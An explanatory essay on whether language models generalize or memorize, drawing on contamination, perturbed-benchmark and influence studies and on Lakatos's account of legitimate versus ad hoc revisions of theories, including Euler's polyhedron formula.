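# Goalpost moving and legitimate refinement in the debate over whether language models generalize or memorize

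## What do people disagree about when they ask whether language models generalize or memorize?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word well. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do programs that write software and, lately, prove theorems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

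Researchers disagree about how language models answer questions correctly. Some attribute the correct answers to memorization, meaning that a model has stored a vast amount of text and answers well when the question resembles something in it. Others attribute them to generalization, meaning that training gives the model methods that also work on questions nobody has asked before. The argument has lasted for years, partly because each word has several meanings and partly because people on both sides revise their claims when a result goes against them, sometimes to make a claim more precise and sometimes only to avoid giving it up.

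### Training data and held-out tests

A model's training data is the text that developers use to train it. For a large model, this runs to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), much of it from the web. Collection stops at a date called the training cutoff. Text written after that date cannot have shaped the model's weights, though a user can still paste it into a question. If a teacher writes an exam question after the cutoff, the model cannot have trained on that question, but it may well have trained on a very similar one.

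Machine learning has long had a standard way to tell learning from recall: developers hold some data out of training and score the program on it. A program that stored every training example would score perfectly on those examples but might be useless on anything else. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt gives the rule in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*: "Split your data into training and test sets".

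*Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) trained a tiny model on a random 12,288 of all 16,384 binary addition problems of a fixed size and tested it on the other 4,096. The model had not seen the test problems in training, so it could not have recalled their answers. The paper also trained a model on the same questions with random answers. No rule connects those answers to the questions, so the model could learn them only by memorizing them.

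Nobody can cleanly split training data from test data when a model has trained on much of the web. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) abandon the usual split because the training data is too large to separate from the benchmarks, the standardized tests on which developers compare models. When test items, or close copies of them, appear in the training data, researchers call it contamination. Hardt compares the result to an exam in which a weaker student may have "crammed better for the test". New benchmarks appear and are beaten "with clockwork regularity", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), and each score raises the question of what the model had trained on.

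### What people call memorization

If a model's training data contains the line "47 + 38 = 85", and the model completes "47 + 38 =" with 85 because of that line, this is verbatim recall. The usual test for verbatim recall is to give the model the start of a passage from its training data and see whether it continues word for word. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes this test and several variants. The test works well on long passages, which no model would reproduce by luck. But it can't show whether a model recalled a two-digit answer, because a model that can add would also write 85.

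Suppose the training data contains the sum only as "38 plus 47 makes 85". A model that gets the sum right because of that sentence is recalling a near copy. Researchers have to decide how close a copy must be to count as memorized, commonly by limiting the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. The limit they choose affects how much memorization they find. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that researchers could extract 1.42% of a sample of Wikipedia passages from the open model OLMo 2 32B when they required exact matches, and 2.57% when they allowed small differences.

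The hardest case is the reuse of a solution template. Suppose the training data contains the trick of adding 38 by adding 40 and taking away 2. The model uses it to correctly answer 47 + 38 and also 56 + 38, a sum that appears nowhere in its data. But when asked for 47 + 36, it still adds 40 and takes away 2, and answers 85 instead of 83.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, looked for errors of this sort in competition mathematics. They rewrote each of 279 hard problems twice with similarly small edits, once so that the original method still worked and once so that it did not. OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong model at the time, solved 95% of the problems that kept the old method and 78% of the others. The second set was also harder, so the drop alone proves little, and the wrong answers are better evidence. One original problem asks for the chance that three people picked at random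 from a round table of ten sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The rewritten problem picks them in order and requires the first to sit beside the second and the second beside the third, which makes it 1/36. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered 1/12. Both models are now long out of date, but the error shows what people mean when they say that a model has memorized a method.

Memorization, in most uses of the word, is success on a task that depends on having seen that item, or a close variant, in training. Verbatim recall and recall of a near copy clearly qualify. Template reuse is a borderline case, because a trick for adding 38 gives right answers to sums that nobody has written down.

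### What people call generalization

A model generalizes when it succeeds on items that differ from the training data in a specified way. Most of the confusion arises because people don't say which difference they mean.

The smallest departure from the training data is a new item of the same kind. If the training data has many two-digit sums but not 56 + 27, a model that answers 83 has generalized in the sense that held-out tests measure. A harder test is to give a model trained only on two-digit sums a longer one, such as 4,786 + 3,857. A model that fully grasps carrying should get 8,643, but one that relies on familiar pairs of numbers probably won't.

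Another way to test a model is to change the rules. In base nine, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, 47 + 38 is 86. Researchers call this a counterfactual task, meaning a familiar task with one convention changed so that relying on remembered answers leads to mistakes. A model that answers 85 has fallen back on base ten. *MatheMagic* (2025) altered the rules of arithmetic and counted how often models still gave the ordinary answer. The 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an open Chinese model, adapted in part but still gave the ordinary answer more often than chance would explain, and less capable versions did so even more often. These models are small by 2026 standards, so the result is more useful as an illustration of the test than as evidence about the best current models.

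Finally, the same sum can appear in a new domain. If a train leaves at 2:47 and takes 38 minutes, it arrives at 3:25. To work this out, the model has to recognize that the problem requires addition and that minutes carry at sixty.

A model that succeeds in one of these senses may not succeed in another. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 449 papers and sorted the tests into six types, including transfer across tasks, languages and domains, and the ability to combine known parts in new ways. They found no real agreement on which type matters. The older practice of splitting one pool of data at random requires only that test items differ from training items, however slightly. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) argues for a stricter rule, under which no test item may be too similar to any training item. A model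 could pass the first test and fail the second, so two people could honestly draw opposite conclusions from the same results. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, shash42 blames much of the disagreement on this and proposes measuring generalization by how far a model can extrapolate correctly from its training data.

### The two broad positions

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University holds a careful version of the view that models owe their success mostly to similarity between problems and their training data. He told Quanta Magazine that his working hypothesis is that models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but nearer to pattern matching. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kambhampati's laboratory found that replacing a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not hurt its performance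 on a formal reasoning task, as it should have if the model had been reasoning through those steps. The hypothesis also accounts for the fast progress in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can therefore give a model a very large number of examples of correct solutions. Kambhampati still acknowledges the achievements, and said "We are in wondrous times" about the unit distance result.

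Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the other side. He said that the model that solved the problem "is reasoning like a human would". Ruis and colleagues provide better evidence for the view that models learn procedures. For two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, they estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions. The answers to the factual questions often appeared in the 500 most influential documents, in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, but the answers to the mathematics questions almost never did. The influential documents for the mathematics questions tended to show a method, such as a formula or code for finding the slope of a line, and a document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others.

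This is good evidence against recall of stored answers, at least for school mathematics and for the sample of training data the researchers could search. It is much weaker evidence against Kambhampati, who could say that applying a method copied from documents to new numbers is approximate retrieval. Both sides agree that models answer questions whose answers they have not stored. They disagree about how well a learned method works on unfamiliar problems. If success depends on similarity to the training data, a model should do worse as items get less familiar, even when the items are no harder. If it depends on learned procedures, performance should fall with difficulty but mostly not with unfamiliarity.

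Many researchers think language models do both. Classical learning theory made this hard to believe because it predicted that a model able to memorize arbitrary data would generalize badly, as infinitefaculty explains in *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*. But *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) opens by noting that a useful model needs both abilities, since it has to recall facts exactly and also write sentences that no one has written before. "The question is not whether models generalize or recite," write Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They removed the components of a model's weights that were most active when it recited training text. Recitation, arithmetic and the recall of facts all fell sharply, while logical reasoning held up.

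The balance between memorization and generalization varies by task. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, measured how closely a model's output probabilities followed the frequency of related phrases in its training data. The link was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for a broad exam of world knowledge and insignificant for translation. Their finding that reasoning relies more on generalization deserves less weight, because the small models in the study solved fewer than 5% of the reasoning problems.

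The way language models do arithmetic may not fit either label. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four older models did short arithmetic problems and found a "bag of heuristics" rather than a stored table or the method that children learn. The heuristics came from many small units, each responding to a pattern in the numbers. One unit, for example, favored answers between 150 and 180 whenever the result of a subtraction fell in that range. Enough of these heuristics together pick out the right answer. Such a model can get a new sum right without having learned a general method for adding, and whether that counts as generalization depends on which of the senses above is meant.

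### Two exchanges

Suppose a model passes a difficult exam that a critic doubted it could pass. The critic responds that the model had already seen the questions, and a defender accuses the critic of moving the goalposts. Here, goalpost moving means changing what would count against a claim after the evidence is in, so that the claim survives without facing new tests. A change that exposes the claim to new tests is legitimate refinement. The two can look identical because both begin with a critic adding a condition.

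Companies often quote their models' scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that leading commercial models can fill in a missing MMLU answer option far more often than chance would allow, which suggests that they trained on the questions. This doesn't show that they passed because of that training, since a model that has seen the questions may also know the subject, as a student who saw an exam in advance might.

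To judge the exchange, one would need to know whether the questions, or near copies, were in the training data, and whether the model would have passed without them. The direct test is to retrain the model without those items, but Xiong and colleagues note that this is far too expensive for a large model. The practical substitute is to test the model on new questions of equal difficulty. One would also need to know what the critic claimed before the exam. If the critic claimed that no language model would pass it, that claim was false, and the remark about the questions is a new claim. If the critic claimed that models fail on questions unlike those in their training data, the exam didn't test that claim, and the critic hasn't changed position. Finally, the critic should be able to name a result that would change their mind, and the defender should say what passing was supposed to show.

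Critics of AI are often accused of moving the goalposts, and they have a long record of declaring things impossible that machines went on to do. But gus1365199, in *Summits and Goalposts*, calls the general charge "too quick". Some abilities seem sufficient for understanding or reasoning until a machine has them, and people can then discover in good faith that they aren't.

It is just as common for a model's defenders to discount a failure. Someone asks a model for 47 + 38 in base nine and it answers 85, which is the sum in base ten. A critic says the model has only memorized ordinary arithmetic. A defender says the prompt, the text that the user typed in, was bad and should have explained base nine or asked the model to work step by step. The defender may have a point, since asking for steps improves the answers of many models. But anyone can blame the prompt after any failure. To judge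 this case, one would need to know whether the better prompt also works on sums that its writer did not use while improving it, how many prompts the defender tried, and whether the new prompt gives away part of the solution. It would also help to know whether the defender counted earlier successes that came from equally crude prompts.

A model's failure can be blamed on its training as well as on the prompt. In 2025 researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models collapsed completely on puzzles past a certain complexity. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the results were wrong and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem. Running the puzzles on newer models would test part of this claim. If they solve the puzzles, the limit that Apple reported no longer holds, but that would not show that the quirk caused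 the original failures, because newer models differ from the old ones in many other ways. Testing the cause would require correcting the quirk in one of the old models and running the puzzles again.

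## How did Lakatos tell a good change to a theory from an evasive one?

In his answer to the Apple researchers, Bubeck kept the claim that models reason and blamed a quirk in the training of older models. Scientists defend theories in the same way when a prediction fails but they still trust the theory behind it, and often they are right to. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) tried to work out when this defense is reasonable and when it is evasive.

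### Why something else can always take the blame

Newton's laws of motion and gravitation alone do not fix where Mars will appear tonight. An astronomer must add the positions, masses and speeds of the bodies in the solar system, and must assume that no unknown body is pulling on them. Philosophers call these additions auxiliary hypotheses. If the laws and the auxiliary hypotheses together imply that Mars will be in a certain spot, and Mars is somewhere else, logic shows only that they are not all true. Anyone who wants to keep the laws can change an auxiliary hypothesis instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) traces this point to the physicist Pierre Duhem. For the same reason, a language model's defenders can always attribute its failure on a test to the prompt.

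Karl Popper, in whose department Lakatos worked, held that honest scientists state in advance which observations would make them give up a theory. Lakatos thought the best scientists had broken this rule and were right to do so. For example, Copernicus's theory that the Earth circles the Sun, published in 1543, implied that nearer stars should shift slightly against farther ones over a year. Astronomers kept the theory even though the shift was too small for any instrument to detect until 1838.

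When an observation conflicts with a theory, the observation may also be at fault, because it rests on theories of its own. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine's at 35.5, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that Prout's idea had no foundation. But 35.5 counted against Prout only if the gas in the flask was a single pure element, and chemists took it to be one because it had been through every purifying procedure they knew. Ordinary chlorine is in fact a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, which ordinary chemical purification does not separate. Prout's defenders had blamed impure samples for decades, and they were right, though none of them could have said what the impurity was.

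### The hard core and the belt around it

If a single failure cannot settle the fate of a theory, people have to judge something larger. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, proposed judging a series of theories that share central assumptions, which he called a research programme. The central assumptions are its hard core, and supporters decide not to give them up when a prediction fails. They instead revise or replace auxiliary hypotheses, which form a protective belt around the hard core. In Newton's programme, the laws of motion and gravitation are the hard core, and the number of planets belongs to the belt.

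Lakatos described two sets of rules that guide a research programme. The negative heuristic forbids supporters to blame the hard core when a prediction fails. The positive heuristic is a rough plan for developing the protective belt, and it often calls for changes before any failure prompts them. Newton began with one point-like planet circling a fixed Sun, although his own third law ruled out a fixed Sun. He next let the Sun and planet revolve around their common center of gravity, then added more planets, then replaced the points with balls. The mathematics of that last step delayed his book by more than ten years. Later he let the balls spin, and then let the planets pull on one another. He knew that each early version was false and had a good idea of what would replace it. In the opposite pattern, supporters wait for the next failure and then look for an explanation.

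Lakatos used to tell his students a story about an imaginary planet that strays from its predicted path. A follower of Newton suggests that a small unknown planet is disturbing it. No telescope finds one, so the follower suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it and sends up a satellite to look for the cloud. The satellite finds nothing, and the follower begins to doubt the theory behind the satellite's instruments. Lakatos presents this as science at its best, so long as some of the conjectures eventually come true, whereas it would count as stubbornness under Popper's rule. Each conjecture predicts what other people should find and where they should look.

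### Two tests, and four cases

Lakatos used two tests and credited Popper with the basic idea behind both. A change to a theory is theoretically progressive if the new version has more content than the old one, meaning that it rules out more possible observations and so predicts something new. The change is empirically progressive if some of the new predictions come true. A research programme is progressive if its changes consistently pass the theoretical test and at least occasionally pass the empirical one, and degenerating otherwise. Lakatos required only occasional empirical success because confirmation can take decades.

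The standard example of success is Neptune. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus kept drifting from the path that Newton's laws implied for a solar system of seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each assumed that the laws were right and calculated the mass and orbit that an eighth planet would need to cause the drift. Astronomers searched for the planet and found it in 1846. Adams and Leverrier had assumed the planet to remove a failure, and they had worked out its details entirely from the data it was meant to explain. Neither fact counts against the assumption, because astronomers could also use it to predict where they would see a new planet.

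Leverrier reasoned the same way about Mercury, whose orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's laws predict. He proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Observers searched for it during eclipses and found nothing. Both changes passed the theoretical test, but only Neptune passed the empirical one, so Vulcan was a legitimate refinement that turned out to be false.

The usual contrast is with the epicycles of Ptolemy's Earth-centered astronomy. Mars mostly drifts eastward against the stars, but from time to time it stops, moves westward for a while and then turns east again. A planet on a single circle around the Earth would never do this. So astronomers put Mars on a small circle, the epicycle, whose center travelled around the large one, and they chose the size and speed that reproduced the backward loops. As people usually tell the story, the epicycle was ad hoc because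 it only reproduced the loops it was designed to reproduce, and nobody could test it in any other way.

In *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, the philosopher Worrall points out that, contrary to the usual story, Ptolemy's epicycle for Mars passed an independent test. The epicycle brings Mars closest to the Earth in the middle of a backward loop, so if nearer planets look brighter, Mars should be brightest then, and it is. On Copernicus's theory, the Earth periodically overtakes Mars, and both the loops and the brightness follow without anyone having to choose the size of a circle. Worrall concludes that the evidence gives Ptolemy some support and Copernicus more.

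Worrall finds a purer case of evasion in Immanuel Velikovsky, who held that a huge body broke away from Jupiter, passed close to the Earth as a comet, caused events such as the parting of the Red Sea, and then became the planet Venus. Every literate culture of the time should have recorded disasters on that scale, but several cultures with good records did not mention them. Velikovsky claimed that the shock had caused collective amnesia in these peoples. The only evidence for the amnesia was the missing records it was supposed to explain, and the claim led to no further prediction that a historian could check.

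Lakatos's favorite example was Marxism. It had predicted that workers under capitalism would become absolutely poorer, that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialized society, that socialist societies would have no revolutions, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with one another. These predictions were bold, so early Marxism passed the theoretical test, but they all failed, so it did not pass the empirical one. Marxists then explained rising wages by a theory of imperialism and found reasons why the revolution had come first in backward Russia, why Hungary had revolted in 1956 and why China had quarrelled with the Soviet Union. Lakatos objected that these additions were "cooked up after the event". On his account, they predicted nothing new, so the programme no longer passed the theoretical test either.

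Lakatos claimed that Marxism had never successfully predicted a striking new fact. He was not a neutral judge. He had helped the Communists take power in Hungary, and they later imprisoned him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he wanted a criterion that would exclude Soviet Marxism from science. His bias is a reason to check his claim, which depends on whether additions such as the theory of imperialism ever led to new predictions that came true.

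### Saving a theorem about solids

Before he wrote about physics, Lakatos studied the same maneuvers in mathematics, where a counterexample can't be blamed on a faulty instrument. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963), the first of four articles, presents a teacher and pupils arguing about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. For a cube, the number of corners (V) minus the number of edges (E) plus the number of faces (F) is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a pyramid with a square base, it is 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. Leonhard Euler noticed this pattern in 1750 and conjectured that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron.

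The teacher offers a proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in 1811. The teacher imagines that the surface is made of thin rubber, cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat on a blackboard. If the solid's total is 2, the flat network's total should be 1, because one face has gone. The teacher then draws diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total does not change. Next, the teacher removes the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a corner and a face, and neither changes the total. The last triangle has a total of 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the solid's total was 2.

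The pupils then produce solids for which the total is not 2. The two most famous, listed just below the cube in the table, are a cube with a cube-shaped hollow sealed inside it and a picture frame with beveled corners.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubic hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Small cube glued to the middle of a larger cube's top | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
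| Cube with a square tunnel drilled straight through | 16 | 24 | 10 | 2 |

One pupil, Gamma, argues that a single counterexample refutes a conjecture, so the class should scrap it and start again. The teacher refuses because the formula works for a great many solids and the proof must have established something about them.

Another pupil, Delta, denies that the hollow cube is a polyhedron and calls it a monster. Delta says a polyhedron is a surface, and the hollow cube has two. When someone joins two pyramids along an edge, making one connected surface for which V − E + F = 3, Delta adds a clause to rule that out, and another to rule out the picture frame. Each time, Delta insists that this is what the word always meant. Lakatos called this method monster-barring. An exasperated pupil suggests defining a polyhedron as a solid for which V − E + F = 2, which would end the dispute.

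Suppose that Delta agreed and called such solids Eulerian. The theorem would then read "for all Eulerian polyhedra, V − E + F = 2", which means "every solid whose total is 2 has a total of 2". No solid could refute this, because the theorem would not apply to a solid with any other total. The theorem would be certainly true, but it would have no content. The mathematician Ludwig Schläfli did reason this way in 1852, when he rejected a star-shaped solid with 12 corners, 30 edges and 12 faces as not a genuine polyhedron because its total was −6 rather than 2.

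Exception-barring is more honest. The mathematician accepts the counterexample as a real polyhedron and restricts the theorem, either by listing the exceptions ("all polyhedra without hollows or tunnels") or by limiting it to a safe class ("all convex polyhedra", meaning those without dents). But the list may be incomplete, and the convex version leaves out shapes for which the theorem holds, such as an L-shaped block, whose total is 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

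In the last method, lemma-incorporation, the class goes back to the proof to find the step that the counterexample breaks. The hollow cube and the picture frame do not stretch flat once a face is removed, though Cauchy had assumed that every solid would. The class writes this hidden assumption into the theorem as a condition, so the theorem now covers only solids that meet it. This narrows the claim, just as "Eulerian" did. But anyone can check whether a surface stretches flat without counting anything, so a solid that meets the condition and has a total other than 2 would still refute the theorem.

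A small cube glued to the top of a larger one is such a solid. Its surface stretches flat, but its total is 3. Cauchy's second step fails because the top of the larger cube is now a ring around the smaller one, and a diagonal from an outer corner of the ring to an inner corner adds an edge without splitting the face in two. So the theorem also needs the condition that no face has a hole in it. With both conditions the theorem is true, but it leaves out solids such as the drilled cube, which breaks both conditions and still has a total of 2.

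Mathematicians eventually improved on the list of conditions with a formula that holds for all the solids in the table: V − E + F = 2(S − G) + R, where S is the number of separate surfaces, G the number of tunnels and R the number of holes in faces. The hollow cube has two surfaces, which gives 4. The picture frame has a tunnel, which gives 0. The drilled cube has a tunnel and two ring-shaped faces, which gives 0 + 2 = 2. Solids that had refuted Euler's conjecture became instances of a more general law, which also gives a definite number for solids that the narrowed theorem did not cover.

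Delta's position was not simply dishonest, because nobody had defined "polyhedron" when the class began. Everyone thought they knew what it meant, and the teacher remarks that people usually propose definitions only after a counterexample turns up. Words such as "reasoning" and "memorization" are in much the same state. A critic who defines one of them only after a model has succeeded may be doing what Delta did or what the teacher did. To tell which, we can ask whether anyone can apply the new condition, such as "not by memorization", without first knowing the test result.

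In his later work, Lakatos classed monster-barring and exception-barring among the moves that reduce a theory's content. But he was lenient about exceptions, since every theory has some. He did not much mind whether people called an awkward case a refutation or an exception, as long as they kept treating it as a problem to solve.

### What counts as a new prediction

Critics soon found problems with the two tests, starting with the word "novel". Lakatos at first counted a prediction as novel only if nobody expected it, which excluded facts already known. But astronomers had known about the anomaly in the turning of Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the right figure for it. Under the original rule, Einstein gets no credit for this result, a conclusion almost no physicist would accept.

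In 1973 Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos's, proposed an amendment, which Lakatos accepted. Under it, a known fact can count as novel for a theory if the theory was not devised to explain it. A scientist may not use the same fact both to build a theory and to support it, for the same reason that machine learning researchers do not test a model on its training data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some may find the amendment suspiciously ad hoc, since Zahar made it to deal with Mercury. It does fairly well by Lakatos's own standard, because he and Zahar later applied it to a case that had not prompted it, the victory of Copernicus over Ptolemy.

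Zahar's amendment makes a theory's merits depend on what its author was trying to explain. Votsis (2016), in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, imagines two scientists who independently arrive at the same hypothesis, but only one of them is trying to explain a certain fact. The hypothesis is then both ad hoc and not ad hoc. Historians also often cannot tell what a scientist was trying to explain. Carrier, in *On Novel Facts*, collects rival accounts of what led Antoine Lavoisier to his oxygen theory of combustion: the bubbling off of gases, the nature of the gaseous state, the composition of acids, or the weight that metals gain when heated. Each account would remove a different fact from the evidence for the theory. John Earman and Clark Glymour argued in 1978 that Einstein had been trying to explain Mercury's orbit all along, and Votsis finds their argument convincing. If they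 are right, the amendment fails in the case that prompted it.

Worrall asks which facts were needed to build the theory, whatever its author had in mind. If a fact was needed to set an adjustable part of the theory, it cannot also support the theory as a whole. Astronomers used the path of Uranus to work out Neptune's mass and orbit, so that path gives Newton's laws no extra support, but the sighting of Neptune does. Carrier accepts that this rule is clear for adjustable quantities but thinks it leaves many real cases undecided.

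Under Carrier's own proposal, a hypothesis's explanation of a fact is not ad hoc if the hypothesis also explains at least one independent fact that the rival theory gets wrong or does not cover. It doesn't matter which of these facts the hypothesis was originally meant to explain. Evangelista Torricelli supposed that the weight of the air pushes water up a suction pump, which explained why pumps could not raise it more than about ten meters. This also implied that mercury, being denser, would rise to a proportionally lower height, and that any column would be shorter on a mountain, where there is less air above. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

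This version seems the most usable for disputes about language models, where people rarely record what prompted a revision. But because it allows facts that were known beforehand, a clever defender can search old results for a second one that happens to fit. A prediction made before the result is in cannot be fitted in this way, so it is safer evidence.

### Whether anyone can measure content

Both tests depend on the idea that a new version of a theory can have more content than the old one. Popper had offered six ways of making this exact, and in 1976 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed that five of them fail. As Worrall reconstructs the argument, a revision generally contradicts the theory it replaces, so it cannot keep all the old consequences and add new ones. If a theory's content is everything that follows from it, then the revision does not have more content in that sense. For example,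 the astronomy of seven planets implied that nobody would ever see an eighth, and the astronomy of eight planets implies the opposite, so each has consequences that the other lacks.

Defining a theory's content as the set of observations it rules out does not show which of two theories has more content. The old astronomy ruled out seeing Neptune and the new one rules out its absence, so neither set contains the other. Counting consequences does not help either, since every theory has infinitely many. Another definition sets content equal to one minus the theory's probability, but Popper held that every universal law has a probability of zero, which would give all of them the same content.

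Worrall accepts all this and tries to defend the intuition. For a revision such as positing Neptune, he counts the correct predictions that the revised theory adds to those of the old one, rather than comparing totals, and he excludes the data used to make the revision. Positing Neptune passes this test, but positing Vulcan does not. Velikovsky's amnesia hypothesis correctly implies that certain cultures left no record of a catastrophe, but this does not count in its favor because he used the missing records to construct it.

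Larger changes need another step. Galileo held that a falling body accelerates at a constant rate. On Newton's theory the acceleration is GM/r², where G is a constant, M the mass of the Earth and r the distance to its center, so it grows slightly as the body falls. The two laws contradict each other, but over the height of the tower of Pisa the acceleration changes by only about two parts in 100,000. Newton's theory therefore implies a law so close to Galileo's that no one dropping weights from the tower could have detected the difference, while nothing like Newton's theory follows from Galileo's law. In that sense the later theory keeps the earlier one and adds to it.

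The repair gives up the general scale Popper wanted, on which any two theories could be compared by content. But to judge a particular revision, it is enough to ask which observations, apart from the failure that prompted the change, could count against the new version but not the old one.

A change can add a successful prediction to a theory without improving it. Votsis takes the hypothesis that Zeus lights up the sky with thunderbolts when he is angry, and adds the statement that falling bodies near the Earth accelerate at about 9.81 meters per second squared. The combination makes a testable prediction that comes true, but this doesn't support the part about Zeus, because the prediction would stand without it. Neptune's position, by contrast, follows only from Newton's laws and the assumption of a new planet taken together. Votsis proposes a formal measure of how disconnected the parts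 of a hypothesis are, but concedes that nobody could apply it in practice in its present form.

### Comebacks

Prout's idea looked finished in 1860 and came back some fifty years later. Lakatos concluded that a programme in trouble can always recover if scientists produce a new version with more content and confirm some of that content, and he set no time limit. Paul Feyerabend, a friend of his and a persistent critic of rules in science, saw a dilemma here. If the method requires scientists to abandon degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered, which was Lakatos's own complaint against Popper. If it lets them continue, it forbids nothing and is hard to distinguish from Feyerabend's slogan "Anything goes".

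Lakatos replied that his method is for appraising programmes, not for advising scientists. He thought people could keep working on a degenerating programme if they admitted that it had stopped making novel predictions or that its predictions had failed. Feyerabend compared this to a police force that can call people criminals but cannot arrest anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no worked-out answer in Lakatos's surviving letters and treats the problem as open.

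Feyerabend is right that Lakatos's method has no rule for when to give up a theory. But it does rule out presenting a series of after-the-fact explanations as successes, and that may be enough to support a charge of goalpost moving. A critic can keep doubting that models reason, and a defender can keep believing it, without breaking any rule. Either is at fault only if they claim that their position survived a test when a revision exempted it from that test.

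Appraisals can also go badly wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, applied the method to research on intelligence tests. One programme attributed differences in average scores between groups to environment, and its rival attributed them to heredity. Urbach judged the environmental programme to be degenerating by comparison. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence from fourteen countries that scores had risen enormously from one generation to the next. Heredity could not explain this rise, now called the Flynn effect, because the higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers. The finding put the environmental programme ahead. It shows that environment can produce very large differences between groups, which hereditarians had found hard to believe, though not that environment explains every such difference.

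Urbach may still have read the record correctly as of 1974. Lakatos thought of appraisal as a continuous scale with pseudoscience at zero, and a programme can move up or down it. "Degenerating" describes how a series of theories has done against its rivals up to a certain date, and a single striking result can change that comparison. If Urbach made a mistake, it was to treat the comparison in 1974 as evidence that the losing side was wrong.

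## When does adding "not by memorization" sharpen a claim, and when does it empty it?

Urbach was judging decades of research, but most charges of goalpost moving concern something much smaller, such as a condition a critic adds to a claim after a model passes an exam. Lakatos's question about content is easier to answer at this scale because an exam has few enough possible results to list. In what follows, a model has memorized a question if it recalls the answer to that question, or to a close copy, from its training data.

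### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a model takes two equally difficult exams on the same subject. The old exam has been on the web for years, so the model has probably trained on it. The examiners wrote the fresh exam after the training cutoff. The table lists four claims a skeptic could make and the outcomes each one rules out.

| Claim | Passes both | Passes only the old exam | Passes only the fresh exam | Fails both |
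|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Models cannot do this" | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Allowed |
| "They cannot, except on questions they have seen" | Ruled out | Allowed | Ruled out | Allowed |
| "They pass the old questions by recall and will fail the fresh ones" | Ruled out | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| "Any success must be memorization" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

If the model passes the old exam, the claim "models cannot do this" is false. A skeptic can then add "except on questions they have seen," but a bare exception like this always removes at least one result that could have refuted the claim and adds none. Popper's rule, which the philosopher Patrick Maher quotes in *Popper on Auxiliary Hypotheses*, was to accept an added assumption only if it makes the theory easier to test.

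Alan Chalmers (1999), in *What Is This Thing Called Science?*, illustrates the rule with the claim that bread nourishes. In a French village, many people died after eating bread that was made in the normal way from normally grown wheat. Someone could rescue the claim by saying that all bread nourishes except that batch. But every test of the revised claim was already a test of the original, and that batch no longer counts as a test. Someone else could say that all bread nourishes except bread from wheat that carries a particular fungus. This exception adds new tests that the claim could fail. Scientists can look for the fungus in the village's wheat, grow it on clean wheat and see whether the bread still nourishes, or analyze it for known poisons.

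In the exam example, recall corresponds to the fungus. The claim that the model passed by recall and will fail the fresh exam rules out three outcomes, as many as the original claim did. But the only outcome it rules out that the bare exception doesn't is the model failing both exams, and everyone already knows that the model passed one. Given that result, both claims rule out only a pass on the fresh exam.

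Naming a mechanism therefore helps only if it predicts something outside the table. If the model recalls answers, it should sometimes give the original answer when someone changes an old question so that the answer is different, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with the round table. It should also do best on the questions that appear most often on the web. The bare exception implies neither.

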